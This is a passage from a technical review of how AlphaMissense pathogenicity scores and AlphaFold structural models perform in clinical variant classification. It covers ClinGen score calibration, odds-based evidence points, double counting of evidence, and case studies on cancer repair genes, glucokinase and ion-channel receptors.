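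The baseline reaches 0.74 even though it gives every variant in a gene the same score and so can't distinguish between two variants of one gene. A predictor can therefore score well partly by recognising genes in which most reported variants are pathogenic. Rastogi and colleagues checked for this with 2,140 variants from 504 genes, chosen so that each gene had equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants. AlphaMissense did no worse on this set, so its result does not come from recognising such genes.

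Other kinds of circularity are harder to exclude. Laboratories could have used programs similar to AlphaMissense to classify the test variants, though not AlphaMissense itself, because its scores only came out in September 2023. Some of the benign test variants may also have been benign examples in AlphaMissense's training, since Rastogi and colleagues did not remove variants that appear in population databases.

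Laboratory measurements of mutant proteins avoid the problem of clinical labels. Gerasimavicius and colleagues describe a benchmark that tested 97 predictors against such measurements, and AlphaMissense was among the best. CPT-1, which combines its inputs in a simple linear model, did slightly better than AlphaMissense, even after the benchmark left out the five proteins used to train CPT-1.

### Membrane proteins and disordered regions

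AlphaMissense performs at least as well in the membrane-crossing stretches of proteins as in the other parts of membrane proteins, although these stretches could plausibly be harder to assess because they consist largely of water-avoiding amino acids and vary less between species. Its classification matches ClinVar's for 88% of variants in membrane-crossing stretches and contradicts it for 6%, compared with 85% and 8% in the other parts. It classes the rest as ambiguous. Agreement is poorer for disordered stretches that interact with membranes, although few classified variants lie in them.

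The quality of the reference data can matter as much as the type of protein. For CFTR, the chloride channel affected in cystic fibrosis, AlphaMissense's classifications correlate with ClinVar's at only 0.48, but at 0.73 with those in CFTR2, a database maintained by specialists in the disease. AlphaMissense correctly classified 98 of the 102 pathogenic variants in CFTR2 and 16 of the 20 benign ones. It misclassified three of the other four benign variants as pathogenic, so a high score can be wrong even for a protein on which AlphaMissense does well.

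### DNA-repair genes in cancer

In *AlphaMissense for Identifying Pathogenic Missense Mutations in DNA Damage Repair Genes*, Yazaki, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions against tumours instead of databases. They found 6,743 different missense mutations in six genes, using sequencing data from 56,965 cancer patients. AlphaMissense rated 1,182 of these as pathogenic although neither the literature nor the cancer database OncoKB did. The researchers tested whether tumours with these newly flagged mutations behave as if the gene were broken.

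Cells that lose BRCA1, BRCA2, PALB2 or RAD51C repair broken DNA badly, which leaves a characteristic pattern of mutations. Yazaki and colleagues found this pattern in 67% of tumours with a mutation in these genes that AlphaMissense had newly flagged as pathogenic, 62% of those with a known pathogenic mutation and 35% of those with a mutation rated benign. These figures are rough, because the newly flagged group had only 18 patients and the pattern seems to be a noisy marker, given how often it appeared with benign mutations.

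The results for ATM, another repair gene, come from more patients. Tumours with a damaged ATM gene tend to respond well to radiotherapy. Among 168 patients given radiotherapy, irradiated tumours with newly flagged ATM mutations progressed at a little over half the rate of those with mutations rated benign (hazard ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.95).

AlphaMissense failed on POLE, the gene for an enzyme that copies DNA and corrects its own copying errors. Cancer-causing mutations in POLE disable this correction, so the tumours accumulate very many mutations. Of 279 patients with POLE mutations newly flagged by AlphaMissense, only two had tumours with both this very high number and the expected pattern of mutations.

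Yazaki and colleagues concluded that a poor AlphaFold structure could not explain this failure, because AlphaFold's confidence was high in the functional parts of POLE, as it was in those of ATM, BRCA1 and BRCA2. Their own data are less clear, because POLE's predicted structure matched the experimental one worst of the four, with an RMSD of 3.32 Å. However, four proteins are too few to show whether accuracy varies with structural quality, and in a large protein an RMSD of that size may come mostly from a shift between domains.

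Their other explanation is more convincing. A POLE mutation drives cancer only if the enzyme can no longer correct errors but still copies DNA. AlphaMissense was trained to recognise substitutions that populations do not tolerate, and a mutation that stops the enzyme from copying DNA would be one of them. In 243 of the 279 patients, the flagged mutation lay outside the part of the enzyme that corrects errors. Many of these mutations could well damage the protein without causing this kind of tumour.

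### How laboratories weigh a score

Clinical laboratories classify a variant by combining several kinds of evidence rather than relying on a single score. Most follow rules published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The rules give each kind of evidence a code. For example, PM2 stands for absence from population databases, PM1 for a position in a critical part of the protein, PS3 for laboratory tests that show damage, PP3 for a computer prediction that the variant is harmful, and BP4 for a computer prediction that it is harmless.

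Each code has a strength, which laboratories can express as points. A variant with a total of 0 to 5 points remains of uncertain significance, one with 6 to 9 is likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more is pathogenic (Mayo Foundation teaching slides, 2026). Evidence that a variant is harmless earns negative points. The points represent probabilities, and each strength multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by a given factor (Laner, 2026). "Likely pathogenic" means a probability of at least 90%, and "pathogenic" means at least 99%.

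The original rules let computer predictions count only as Supporting evidence, the weakest level. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) measured how informative these predictions are, and ClinGen, a US-funded consortium that sets standards for classifying genes and variants, then relaxed the limit. *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to AlphaMissense.

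Researchers estimated what share of variants with similar scores were pathogenic in ClinVar, then adjusted that share by assuming that 4.41% of all variants are pathogenic. They repeated this on 10,000 random resamples of the data and set each threshold at the cautious end of the resulting range.

| Strength of evidence for harm | Points | Factor for the odds | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|---|
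| None | 0 | 1 | 0.170 to 0.791 |
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 0.792 to 0.905 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 0.906 to 0.989 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 0.990 or more |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | Never reached |

On the benign side, scores from 0.100 to 0.169 count as Supporting evidence, and lower ones as Moderate.

These thresholds are much stricter than AlphaMissense's own. On DeepMind's scale, a variant that scores 0.7 is "likely pathogenic" and one that scores 0.25 is "likely benign", but neither gets any points from ClinGen. Bergquist and colleagues object to DeepMind labeling 32% of all missense variants "likely pathogenic", because in clinical genetics the term implies several lines of evidence.

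Much of the gap comes from differences in how common pathogenic variants are. According to EMBL-EBI, 8 out of 10 variants with a score of 0.8 are likely to be pathogenic. That can hold only where pathogenic variants are as common as in the ClinVar data used to set the scale. If half of the variants in that data were pathogenic, a score of 0.8 would raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. In a group where only 4.41% of variants are pathogenic, the same factor gives a probability of about 16%. A score of 0.564 would multiply the odds by only 1.3, which is too little even for Supporting evidence.

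AlphaMissense made little difference in practice. Bergquist and colleagues found it at best modestly better than the four programs ClinGen had already recommended. Its results also often match those of older programs. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* examined 2,180 variants of uncertain significance that already had computational evidence of harm. AlphaMissense's ratings matched that evidence for 75% of them, and it rated 15% benign.

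Even Strong computational evidence is not enough for a diagnosis. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* used the programs calibrated earlier to count rare variants with Strong evidence in 300 people with rare diseases, across more than 3,400 disease genes. The median participant had one such variant, and some had as many as four. Many of these variants are probably unrelated to the person's illness.

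### Thresholds for individual genes

A threshold that is right on average can be wrong for a particular gene, as *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) points out. For BRCA1, for example, *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that an AlphaMissense score of 0.75 or more multiplied the odds that a variant is harmful by about 7, which is more than enough for Moderate evidence. Under the general thresholds, a score of 0.75 earns no points, and Moderate evidence starts at 0.906. But the factor of 7 is an average over all BRCA1 variants scoring 0.75 or more, and the factor for a variant just above 0.75 is probably lower.

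*Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* describes a way to set thresholds for each gene for AlphaMissense and two other programs, or for groups of similar protein domains when a gene has too few classified variants. This should help with genes like BRCA1. It can't help where a score is uninformative for a gene, as AlphaMissense's may be for tumours with POLE mutations.

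ACMG, AMP and ClinGen are preparing a new version of the classification rules based entirely on points, which will allow three points for AlphaMissense scores from 0.972 to 0.989. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report a trial of the draft on 30 variants in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. One missense variant with only predictive evidence reached eight points, enough for "likely pathogenic", and every participant classified it that way. Predictive evidence in the draft may include more than a computer score, but the draft would still give predictions more influence than they have now. ClinGen was still revising the trial software in July 2026 and warns against using it for patients.

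### From a prior probability to a posterior probability

Sefid, Dehghan Tezerjani and colleagues (2025), for example, describe a family with MODY, an inherited form of diabetes that a variant in a single gene can cause, in *Genetic Characterization of MODY in Iranian Families Using Multigenerational-Based Whole-Exome Sequencing Approach*. A 13-year-old girl in the family had a new variant of GCK, the gene for glucokinase, an enzyme that acts as a glucose sensor in the pancreas. The variant replaces glycine 162 with arginine. Its AlphaMissense score is 0.997, which counts as Strong evidence under ClinGen's calibration.

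The standard point system starts from a prior probability of 10%, meaning that one in ten such variants would be pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. The calculation uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × factor for the evidence.

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Strong evidence multiplies this by 18.7, which gives 2.08. To convert odds back to a probability, divide them by one plus the odds:

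2.08 / (1 + 2.08) = 68%.

A variant that scores close to the maximum still has about a one in three chance of being harmless. It has four points and remains of uncertain significance until other evidence adds at least two more.

The result depends on the prior probability. ClinGen's calibration used 4.41%, and with that prior, six points reach 90% only if each point multiplies the odds by about 2.4 instead of 2.08. This is why Rastogi and colleagues found that the same score counts as weaker evidence when the prior is lower. With these figures, Strong evidence raises the probability from 4.41% to 61%, close to the 68% above.

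### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each piece of evidence is independent of the rest. Suppose a geneticist also examines the AlphaFold model of normal glucokinase, sees that an arginine would not fit at position 162, and counts this as Moderate evidence. The odds rise from 2.08 to 9.0 (2.08 × 4.33), a probability of 90%, and the variant becomes likely pathogenic.

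But AlphaMissense uses the same alignment and the same kind of structural information as AlphaFold. If AlphaMissense has already given arginine a low probability for the reason the geneticist noticed, the structural argument adds nothing and the correct figure is still 68%. Usually the overlap will be partial. An argument based on facts that AlphaMissense does not take as input, such as an experiment showing that a residue binds a partner protein, is more independent than one based on burial or conservation.

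The ACMG/AMP rules have no separate code for a structural argument. A laboratory can sometimes use PM1 if the residue lies in a critical part of the protein, but such residues also tend to get high scores from prediction programs, which count as evidence under PP3. ClinGen therefore recommends that PM1 and PP3 together count for no more than Strong evidence, or four points.

Sefid and colleagues applied five evidence codes to the glucokinase variant. Three are Moderate: its absence from population databases (PM2), its position in a critical domain (PM1), and other pathogenic variants at the same residue (PM5). Two are Supporting: the gene's low tolerance of missense variants (PP2) and the computer predictions (PP3). The total strength of the evidence depends on how a laboratory handles overlap between the codes.

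| Way of counting | Points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with PP3 as Supporting | 8 | 97.5% |
| PP3 raised to Strong, all other codes in full | 11 | 99.7% |
| PP3 raised to Strong, with PM1 and PP3 limited to four points together | 9 | 98.8% |
| PP3 raised to Strong, without PM1 and PP2 | 8 | 97.5% |

Double counting would move this variant from likely pathogenic to pathogenic, but it would not change the main conclusion, because PM2 and PM5 contribute four points of their own. For a variant without such support, double counting could determine the classification.

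The same caution applies when several programs agree. Sefid and colleagues report that AlphaMissense, SIFT, PolyPhen, MutationTaster and six others all rated the variant as harmful. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent tests, because most of them use the same conservation data. ClinGen asks each laboratory to choose one program in advance, which also stops it from picking the most convenient score afterwards.

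A program's score can also overlap with evidence from population frequency. Bergquist and colleagues avoided calibrating programs that take a variant's frequency as an input, because frequency has its own evidence codes. AlphaMissense does not take frequency as an input, but it was trained on frequency data. It rated slightly fewer variants in the population database gnomAD as harmful than the older program REVEL (12.5% against 13.3%), and they could not tell whether this was because AlphaMissense was more accurate or because it had been trained on gnomAD.

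### Models of the mutant in published reports

Sefid and colleagues also show the structure that AlphaFold 2 predicted from the mutant glucokinase sequence. Next to it is the normal protein from the AlphaFold Database, coloured by AlphaMissense score. Reports of new variants often include pictures like this, and readers can easily take them as a second line of evidence that agrees with the score.

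The picture helps a reader see where residue 162 is and how much larger arginine is than glycine. It may also suggest an experiment, such as measuring whether the mutant enzyme is less stable. But the normal structure with the residue marked would do both. The mutant model can't show whether the enzyme still senses glucose, and the results for destabilised proteins and altered binding sites give no reason to expect AlphaFold to show the damage. Any small difference between the two models might also arise because one is a database entry and the other a new run.

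Sefid and colleagues did not use the mutant model for any of their five codes, so the classification would be the same without it. They acknowledge that they ran no laboratory test on the variant and inferred its effect from computer predictions and from how it was inherited with diabetes in the family. A predicted structure can't replace a test of the enzyme's activity, which could have counted under PS3.

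*Precision medicine for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of genetic data from more than 3.8 million people, linked diseases of the arteries to a variant of the DNA-repair protein DCLRE1B in which tyrosine replaces histidine 61. To explain the link, Fu and colleagues modelled the mutant with AlphaFold 3, estimated its stability with another program and simulated its motion. They report that the mutation disrupts the protein's stability, but they call the work hypothesis-generating and say that it still needs to be tested in experiments.

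The genetic data can show that the variant, or another one inherited with it, is associated with disease. The structural analysis suggests how the variant might act, but does little to confirm that explanation without measurements of the mutant protein or similar models of harmless variants. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Goel, Dudding-Byth and Kamien, 2026), a review by clinical geneticists, sensibly argues for using protein modelling and other AI methods to extend the established classification system, not to replace it.

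### Variants with the same score and opposite effects

A pathogenicity score does not show how a variant causes disease. For example, some glucokinase variants weaken the enzyme and raise blood sugar, while others make it overactive and lower blood sugar, sometimes dangerously. A substitution of either kind can be rare in the population and unusual for its position, so both can get a high score although the patients need different treatment. The same is true of variants in the muscle acetylcholine receptor, which can make its channel stay open too long or close too soon.

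A mutant protein can also cause harm by interfering with the normal one. Many proteins work in groups of two or more, and a patient with one faulty copy of the gene makes both normal and mutant molecules. If a protein works in groups of four, and normal and mutant molecules mix freely in equal numbers, only one group in 16 will be entirely normal. A mutant that joins the groups and disables them can therefore do much more damage than one that the cell destroys. AlphaMissense gives one number for the variant and does not model these mixed groups.

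The score can't separate these cases because AlphaMissense was trained to distinguish variants that occur in populations from those nobody has observed. A variant may be missing because it destroys the protein, makes it overactive or makes it interfere with the normal copy, and the training labels are the same for all three. Most predictors also do worse on the last two kinds, so in genes where such variants are common, a low score is weaker evidence that a variant is benign.

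Comparing a score of this kind with an estimate of stability can help explain why a substitution is harmful. A substitution that looks harmful from its evolutionary record and has a large ΔΔG probably makes the protein unstable. If its ΔΔG is near zero, it more likely affects an active site, a binding surface or the protein's movement. Gerasimavicius and colleagues cite a study that used this approach and attributed about half of the missense variants it examined to a loss of structural integrity. For the other half, the comparison can't show whether the protein does too little, does too much or interferes with the normal copy. That takes a laboratory test or close study of the patient.

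## Sixty-one tested variants of the muscle acetylcholine receptor

Ryan-Phillips and colleagues tested both predicted mutant structures and AlphaMissense on 61 missense variants of the muscle acetylcholine receptor. Laboratory experiments had already shown how each variant affects the receptor, so the test does not rely on clinical labels that may be based partly on computer predictions.

### Three ways the receptor can fail

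A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing acetylcholine. Acetylcholine briefly opens the receptor, a channel in the muscle's membrane that lets positive ions in. In people with a congenital myasthenic syndrome, this signal often fails, so their muscles tire quickly. Symptoms range from mild fatigue to life-threatening breathing crises. Variants in more than 30 genes can cause these syndromes, but those in the receptor's genes account for about half of cases.

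Some variants leave the muscle with too few receptors (deficiency syndrome). Others keep the channel open too long, which gradually damages the muscle (slow-channel syndrome), or let it close too soon to trigger a contraction (fast-channel syndrome). According to *Congenital myasthenic syndromes* (Ramdas, Beeson and Dong, 2024), pyridostigmine, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, is the first choice for deficiency and fast-channel syndromes but makes slow-channel syndrome worse. Patients with slow-channel syndrome can instead take fluoxetine or quinidine, which block the open channel. Inheritance helps identify the syndrome, because slow-channel syndromes are dominant and the other two are recessive.

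The groups can overlap. *The Differing Phenotypes of the Three Most Common Postsynaptic Congenital Myasthenic Syndromes* (Beeson, 2026) notes that some variants both reduce the number of receptors and change how they open. If the shortage is severe, it is the main cause of the disease; otherwise the altered timing matters more.

A mutation that changes only the energy barrier between two shapes, as may happen in antithrombin, can badly alter a channel's timing while the channel still looks normal. A normal supply of receptors also does not mean that they work. *Mouse Model of Fast-Channel Genetic Myasthenic Syndrome Carrying Chrne p.P141L Mutation* (Webster, Maxwell and Dong, 2026) describes mice with a fast-channel variant that causes severe disease in patients. The mice had plenty of receptors and normal-looking connections between nerve and muscle, but their median survival was 16 days.

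### Predicting each mutant subunit

The 61 variants came from the UK's national referral service for these syndromes, in Oxford. Its laboratory measures how many receptors the cells make and records the current through single channels to see how long each channel stays open.

| Group | Variants | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | 23 | Less than 25% of normal receptor expression |
| Slow-channel | 14 | Openings significantly longer than normal |
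| Fast-channel | 5 | Openings significantly shorter than normal |
| Non-pathogenic | 19 | No significant effect on expression or timing |

Ryan-Phillips and colleagues predicted the structures with ColabFold, a faster way to run AlphaFold 2. They modelled each mutant subunit on its own and used no templates, which rules out the artefact that affected the interleukin receptors. From the five models of each sequence, they kept the one with the highest average pLDDT and compared it with the wild-type model.

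They measured how far the atoms had moved and how much AlphaFold's confidence had changed, both across the subunit and near the mutation. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Change from the wild-type model | p, pathogenic against non-pathogenic | p, three disease groups and non-pathogenic |
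|---|---|---|
| RMSD of the whole subunit | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Displacement of the mutated residue and five on either side | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Displacement within 5 Å of the mutation | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average pLDDT of the whole subunit | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| pLDDT of the mutated residue and five on either side | 0.76 | 0.008 |
| pLDDT within 5 Å of the mutation | 0.96 | 0.019 |
| pTM, the overall confidence score | 0.65 | 0.37 |

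No measure separated pathogenic from non-pathogenic variants. The two significant results came from a difference in local confidence between the deficiency and slow-channel groups. When the team merged the slow-channel and fast-channel variants into one group, the p-values fell to 0.003 and 0.008.

Neither result meets a cautious significance threshold for the table's 14 comparisons (0.05/14, or about 0.0036). The evidence is weaker still because the team ran the merged analysis after seeing the first one. The deficiency variants had the higher values, meaning that local confidence fell less, or rose more, around mutations that leave too few receptors. If pLDDT tracked stability, one would expect the opposite. Neither disease group differed significantly from the non-pathogenic variants, so the measure can't help to decide whether a new variant is harmful.

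The sample was large enough to detect a clinically useful measure. By a rough calculation, 42 pathogenic and 19 non-pathogenic variants give an 80% chance of detecting a measure with an AUC of about 0.71. The study could have missed a weaker signal, partly because the team used only one model of each sequence, whereas McBride and colleagues averaged many. The best-scoring mutant and wild-type models could also come from different AlphaFold networks, which would add differences unrelated to the mutation.

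A more serious limit is that each model contained only one of the receptor's five subunits (two α and one each of β, δ and ε). *Structural interplay of anesthetics and paralytics on muscle nicotinic receptors* describes the closely related receptor of an electric ray, in which acetylcholine binds where two subunits meet and helices from the subunits line the pore. A single-subunit model therefore contains only part of each binding site and of the pore, so a mutation in either place has the wrong surroundings, as glutamate 421 did in the one-chain models of catalase.

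### AlphaMissense and a trivial guess

Ryan-Phillips and colleagues then looked up AlphaMissense's classifications and compared them with those of the sequence-based program EVE and of AlamutVP, which many clinical geneticists use. AlamutVP uses several older predictors and population data to suggest a classification under the ACMG rules.

| Method | Correct | Ambiguous | Wrong | Correct among definite calls | AUC |
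|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 39 (63.93%) | 8 | 14 | 39 of 53 (74%) | 0.72 |
| AlamutVP | 17 (27.87%) | 43 | 1 | 17 of 18 (94%) | 0.77 |
| EVE (no score for one variant) | 17 (28.33%) | 29 | 14 | 17 of 31 (55%) | 0.59 |
| Calling every variant pathogenic | 42 (68.85%) | 0 | 19 | 42 of 61 (69%) | 0.50 |

The last row, which is not from the study, shows the result of calling every variant pathogenic. This would be correct for 42 of the 61 variants (69%), which is better than AlphaMissense's 63.93%. It would be useless in practice because every patient would get the same answer, and its AUC is 0.50. AlphaMissense's AUC of 0.72 means that its scores do contain information about these variants, but the percentage correct is a poor way to show it.

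The large gap between AlphaMissense and AlamutVP arises because the study counted ambiguous results as not correct. AlamutVP gave 43 ambiguous results, against 8 for AlphaMissense, but only one wrong answer. When AlamutVP classifies a variant as ambiguous, the variant stays of uncertain significance until more evidence arrives. This is much less harmful than a wrong answer, which could end the search for a diagnosis or start a patient on treatment for the wrong disease.

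Leaving out the ambiguous results is not entirely fair either, because it favours a program that labels hard cases ambiguous. All 18 of AlamutVP's definite calls were "pathogenic", so its 94% doesn't measure how well it recognises harmless variants. The AUC avoids the problem by using the underlying scores, and AlamutVP's AUC is slightly higher. But with so few variants, AlphaMissense's AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13, so the study can't show which of the two is better.

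Ryan-Phillips and colleagues nevertheless judged AlphaMissense the more useful tool because their main measure was the percentage of correct answers, but they concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

AlphaMissense's main weakness was with the harmless variants.

| Laboratory result | Called pathogenic | Ambiguous | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pathogenic | 31 | 6 | 5 |
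| 19 non-pathogenic | 9 | 2 | 8 |

According to the study's introduction, AlphaMissense classified more than half of the non-pathogenic variants as pathogenic, but the results show 9 of 19, or 47%. The share exceeds half only if the two ambiguous variants are included (58%). A sample of 19 is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 71%.

A "pathogenic" call from AlphaMissense was therefore weak evidence. AlphaMissense made that call for 74% of the pathogenic variants and 47% of the others, so the call multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by only 1.6. That would raise a probability of 50% to 61%. ClinGen requires a factor of 2.08 for even Supporting evidence. The factor for AlamutVP is 7.7, though it depends heavily on that program's single error. AlphaMissense's "benign" calls were more informative, and would lower a probability of 50% to 22%. The AlphaMissense figures use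 DeepMind's own cut-offs, and ClinGen's stricter ones might well have removed some of the false alarms.

### AlphaMissense on other channels and muscle diseases

Similar false alarms occurred in a larger study of the NMDA receptor, a four-part channel in the brain that opens in response to glutamate and glycine. *Ligand distances as key predictors of pathogenicity and function in NMDA receptors* (Montanucci, Brünger and colleagues, 2024) compared 201 variants from patients with 631 from the general population. With a cut-off of 0.5, AlphaMissense flagged 97% of the patients' variants but also 40% of the others. Its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked the variants well, and a higher cut-off would have prevented many of the false alarms.

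*Accurate prediction of gain- and loss-of-function missense variants in GABAA receptors* (Boßelmann, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost identical AUC of 0.905 for the GABA-A receptor, a five-part channel from the same family as the muscle receptor. Both figures are well above the 0.72 in the Oxford study.

The choice of harmless variants probably explains part of the gap. The two brain-receptor studies took theirs from the general population. The 19 in Oxford came from a referral service for muscle weakness, so they had presumably looked suspicious enough to test. Such variants are harder to tell from harmful ones, but they are also the ones doctors need help with. Ryan-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the muscle receptor may also be an unusually difficult protein, because its subunits differ and it takes several shapes.

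AlphaMissense had a similar detection rate in another clinical sample, 66 variants from adults in Vienna with various nerve and muscle diseases (Krenn, Schmidt and colleagues 2025, *AlphaMissense prediction for the evaluation of missense variants in the diagnostic setting*). It classified 31 of the 45 pathogenic variants as pathogenic (69%, against 74% in Oxford) and four as benign. It also classified 13 of the 21 variants of uncertain significance as pathogenic. Krenn and colleagues suspect that many of these do cause disease, because their centre reports uncertain variants sparingly, but laboratory tests would be needed to tell how many of the 13 are false positives.

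### Too much function or too little

Montanucci and colleagues found that AlphaMissense's scores had little or no power to predict whether a variant increases or reduces a channel's function. They had more success when they placed the variants on experimental structures of the whole normal receptor, with all four subunits, and measured each residue's distance from the pore and from the sites that bind glutamate, glycine, magnesium and zinc. Variants that reduce the channel's function tended to be closer to the glutamate site, while those that increase it tended to be closer to the magnesium site in the pore.

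A program that combined distances from these binding sites with evolutionary scores correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 77% of the variants tested in the laboratory. Evolutionary scores alone were right for 68%, and always guessing "increased" would have been right for 55%.

This approach would miss many disease-causing variants of the muscle receptor. Montanucci and colleagues left out the number of receptors that reach the cell surface, because that number need not depend on distance from the pore or a binding site. But 23 of the 42 pathogenic variants in Oxford belong to the deficiency group. A program for the muscle receptor would need to predict both the number of receptors at the surface and their timing.

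Boßelmann and colleagues built a program called GENTLY for the GABA-A receptor, where whether a variant increases or decreases function also affects treatment. Doctors should avoid the epilepsy drug vigabatrin in patients whose variant increases function. The team trained GENTLY on 174 variants with a measured gain or loss of function, all tested in complete five-part receptors.

| Information used | AUC for telling gain from loss |
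|---|---|
| Protein features and the patient's symptoms | 0.943 |
| The same, without distances from AlphaFold | 0.942 |
| Protein features only | 0.849 |
| Age at first seizure and symptoms, in a simple decision tree | 0.823 |
| Distances between residues in AlphaFold models only | 0.744 |

The AlphaFold models of the normal subunits were informative, but they added nothing to the information GENTLY already had, such as the positions of known binding sites. The patient's symptoms helped much more. Removing test variants at positions matching those in the training data lowered the AUC without symptoms only from 0.849 to 0.815, so GENTLY had not just memorised positions. The test on new variants is less convincing, because 25 of the 27 increased function and only two reduced it.

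Even an accurate structure of a mutant channel might not show whether the mutation increases or decreases the channel's activity. In the channel TRPV4, replacing leucine 596 with isoleucine, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement, makes the channel open more often. *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* explains that the substitution loosens a latch that normally favours the closed shape. To predict the effect of breaking a contact, one has to know whether that contact holds the channel open or closed. Someone who saw only that the contact was broken might expect a loss of function.

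Some variants have both loss-of-function and gain-of-function effects. Chatelain, Ribeiro de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *SPARC*, scored variants of the heart's hERG potassium channel on an experimental structure and tested 24 of the high-scoring ones in cells. Nineteen cut the current by more than 60%. Geneticists had already classified 17 of the 24 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so this result is limited evidence that the scores can predict harmful variants. The recordings also showed that several variants had mixed effects. R531W, for example, reduced the current by 74% but also made the channel recover faster from inactivation, which on its own would increase the channel's function.

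### Modelling the whole channel

AlphaFold 3 can predict all the subunits of a channel together, and *A brief guideline for the studies of structure-function relationship of ion channels* (2025) recommends using it to study variants in the complete channel. *Predicting the Damaging Potential of Uncharacterized KCNQ1 and KCNE1 Variants* (2025) used experimental structures and AlphaFold 3 models of a heart potassium channel to find which normal residues touch one another in different states of the channel. It inferred that the variants would disturb these contacts, but did not analyse the contacts of the mutant residues.

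Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford test with AlphaFold 3 models of the complete muscle receptor. Modelling all five subunits together would restore the binding sites and the pore, and could reveal a lost contact between subunits. It would not show how long the channel stays open or how many receptors reach the cell surface. *Muscle acetylcholine receptor high resolution structures* (Li, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports a cryo-EM structure of the complete human adult receptor, so a predicted model is no longer needed to locate variants on the normal receptor.
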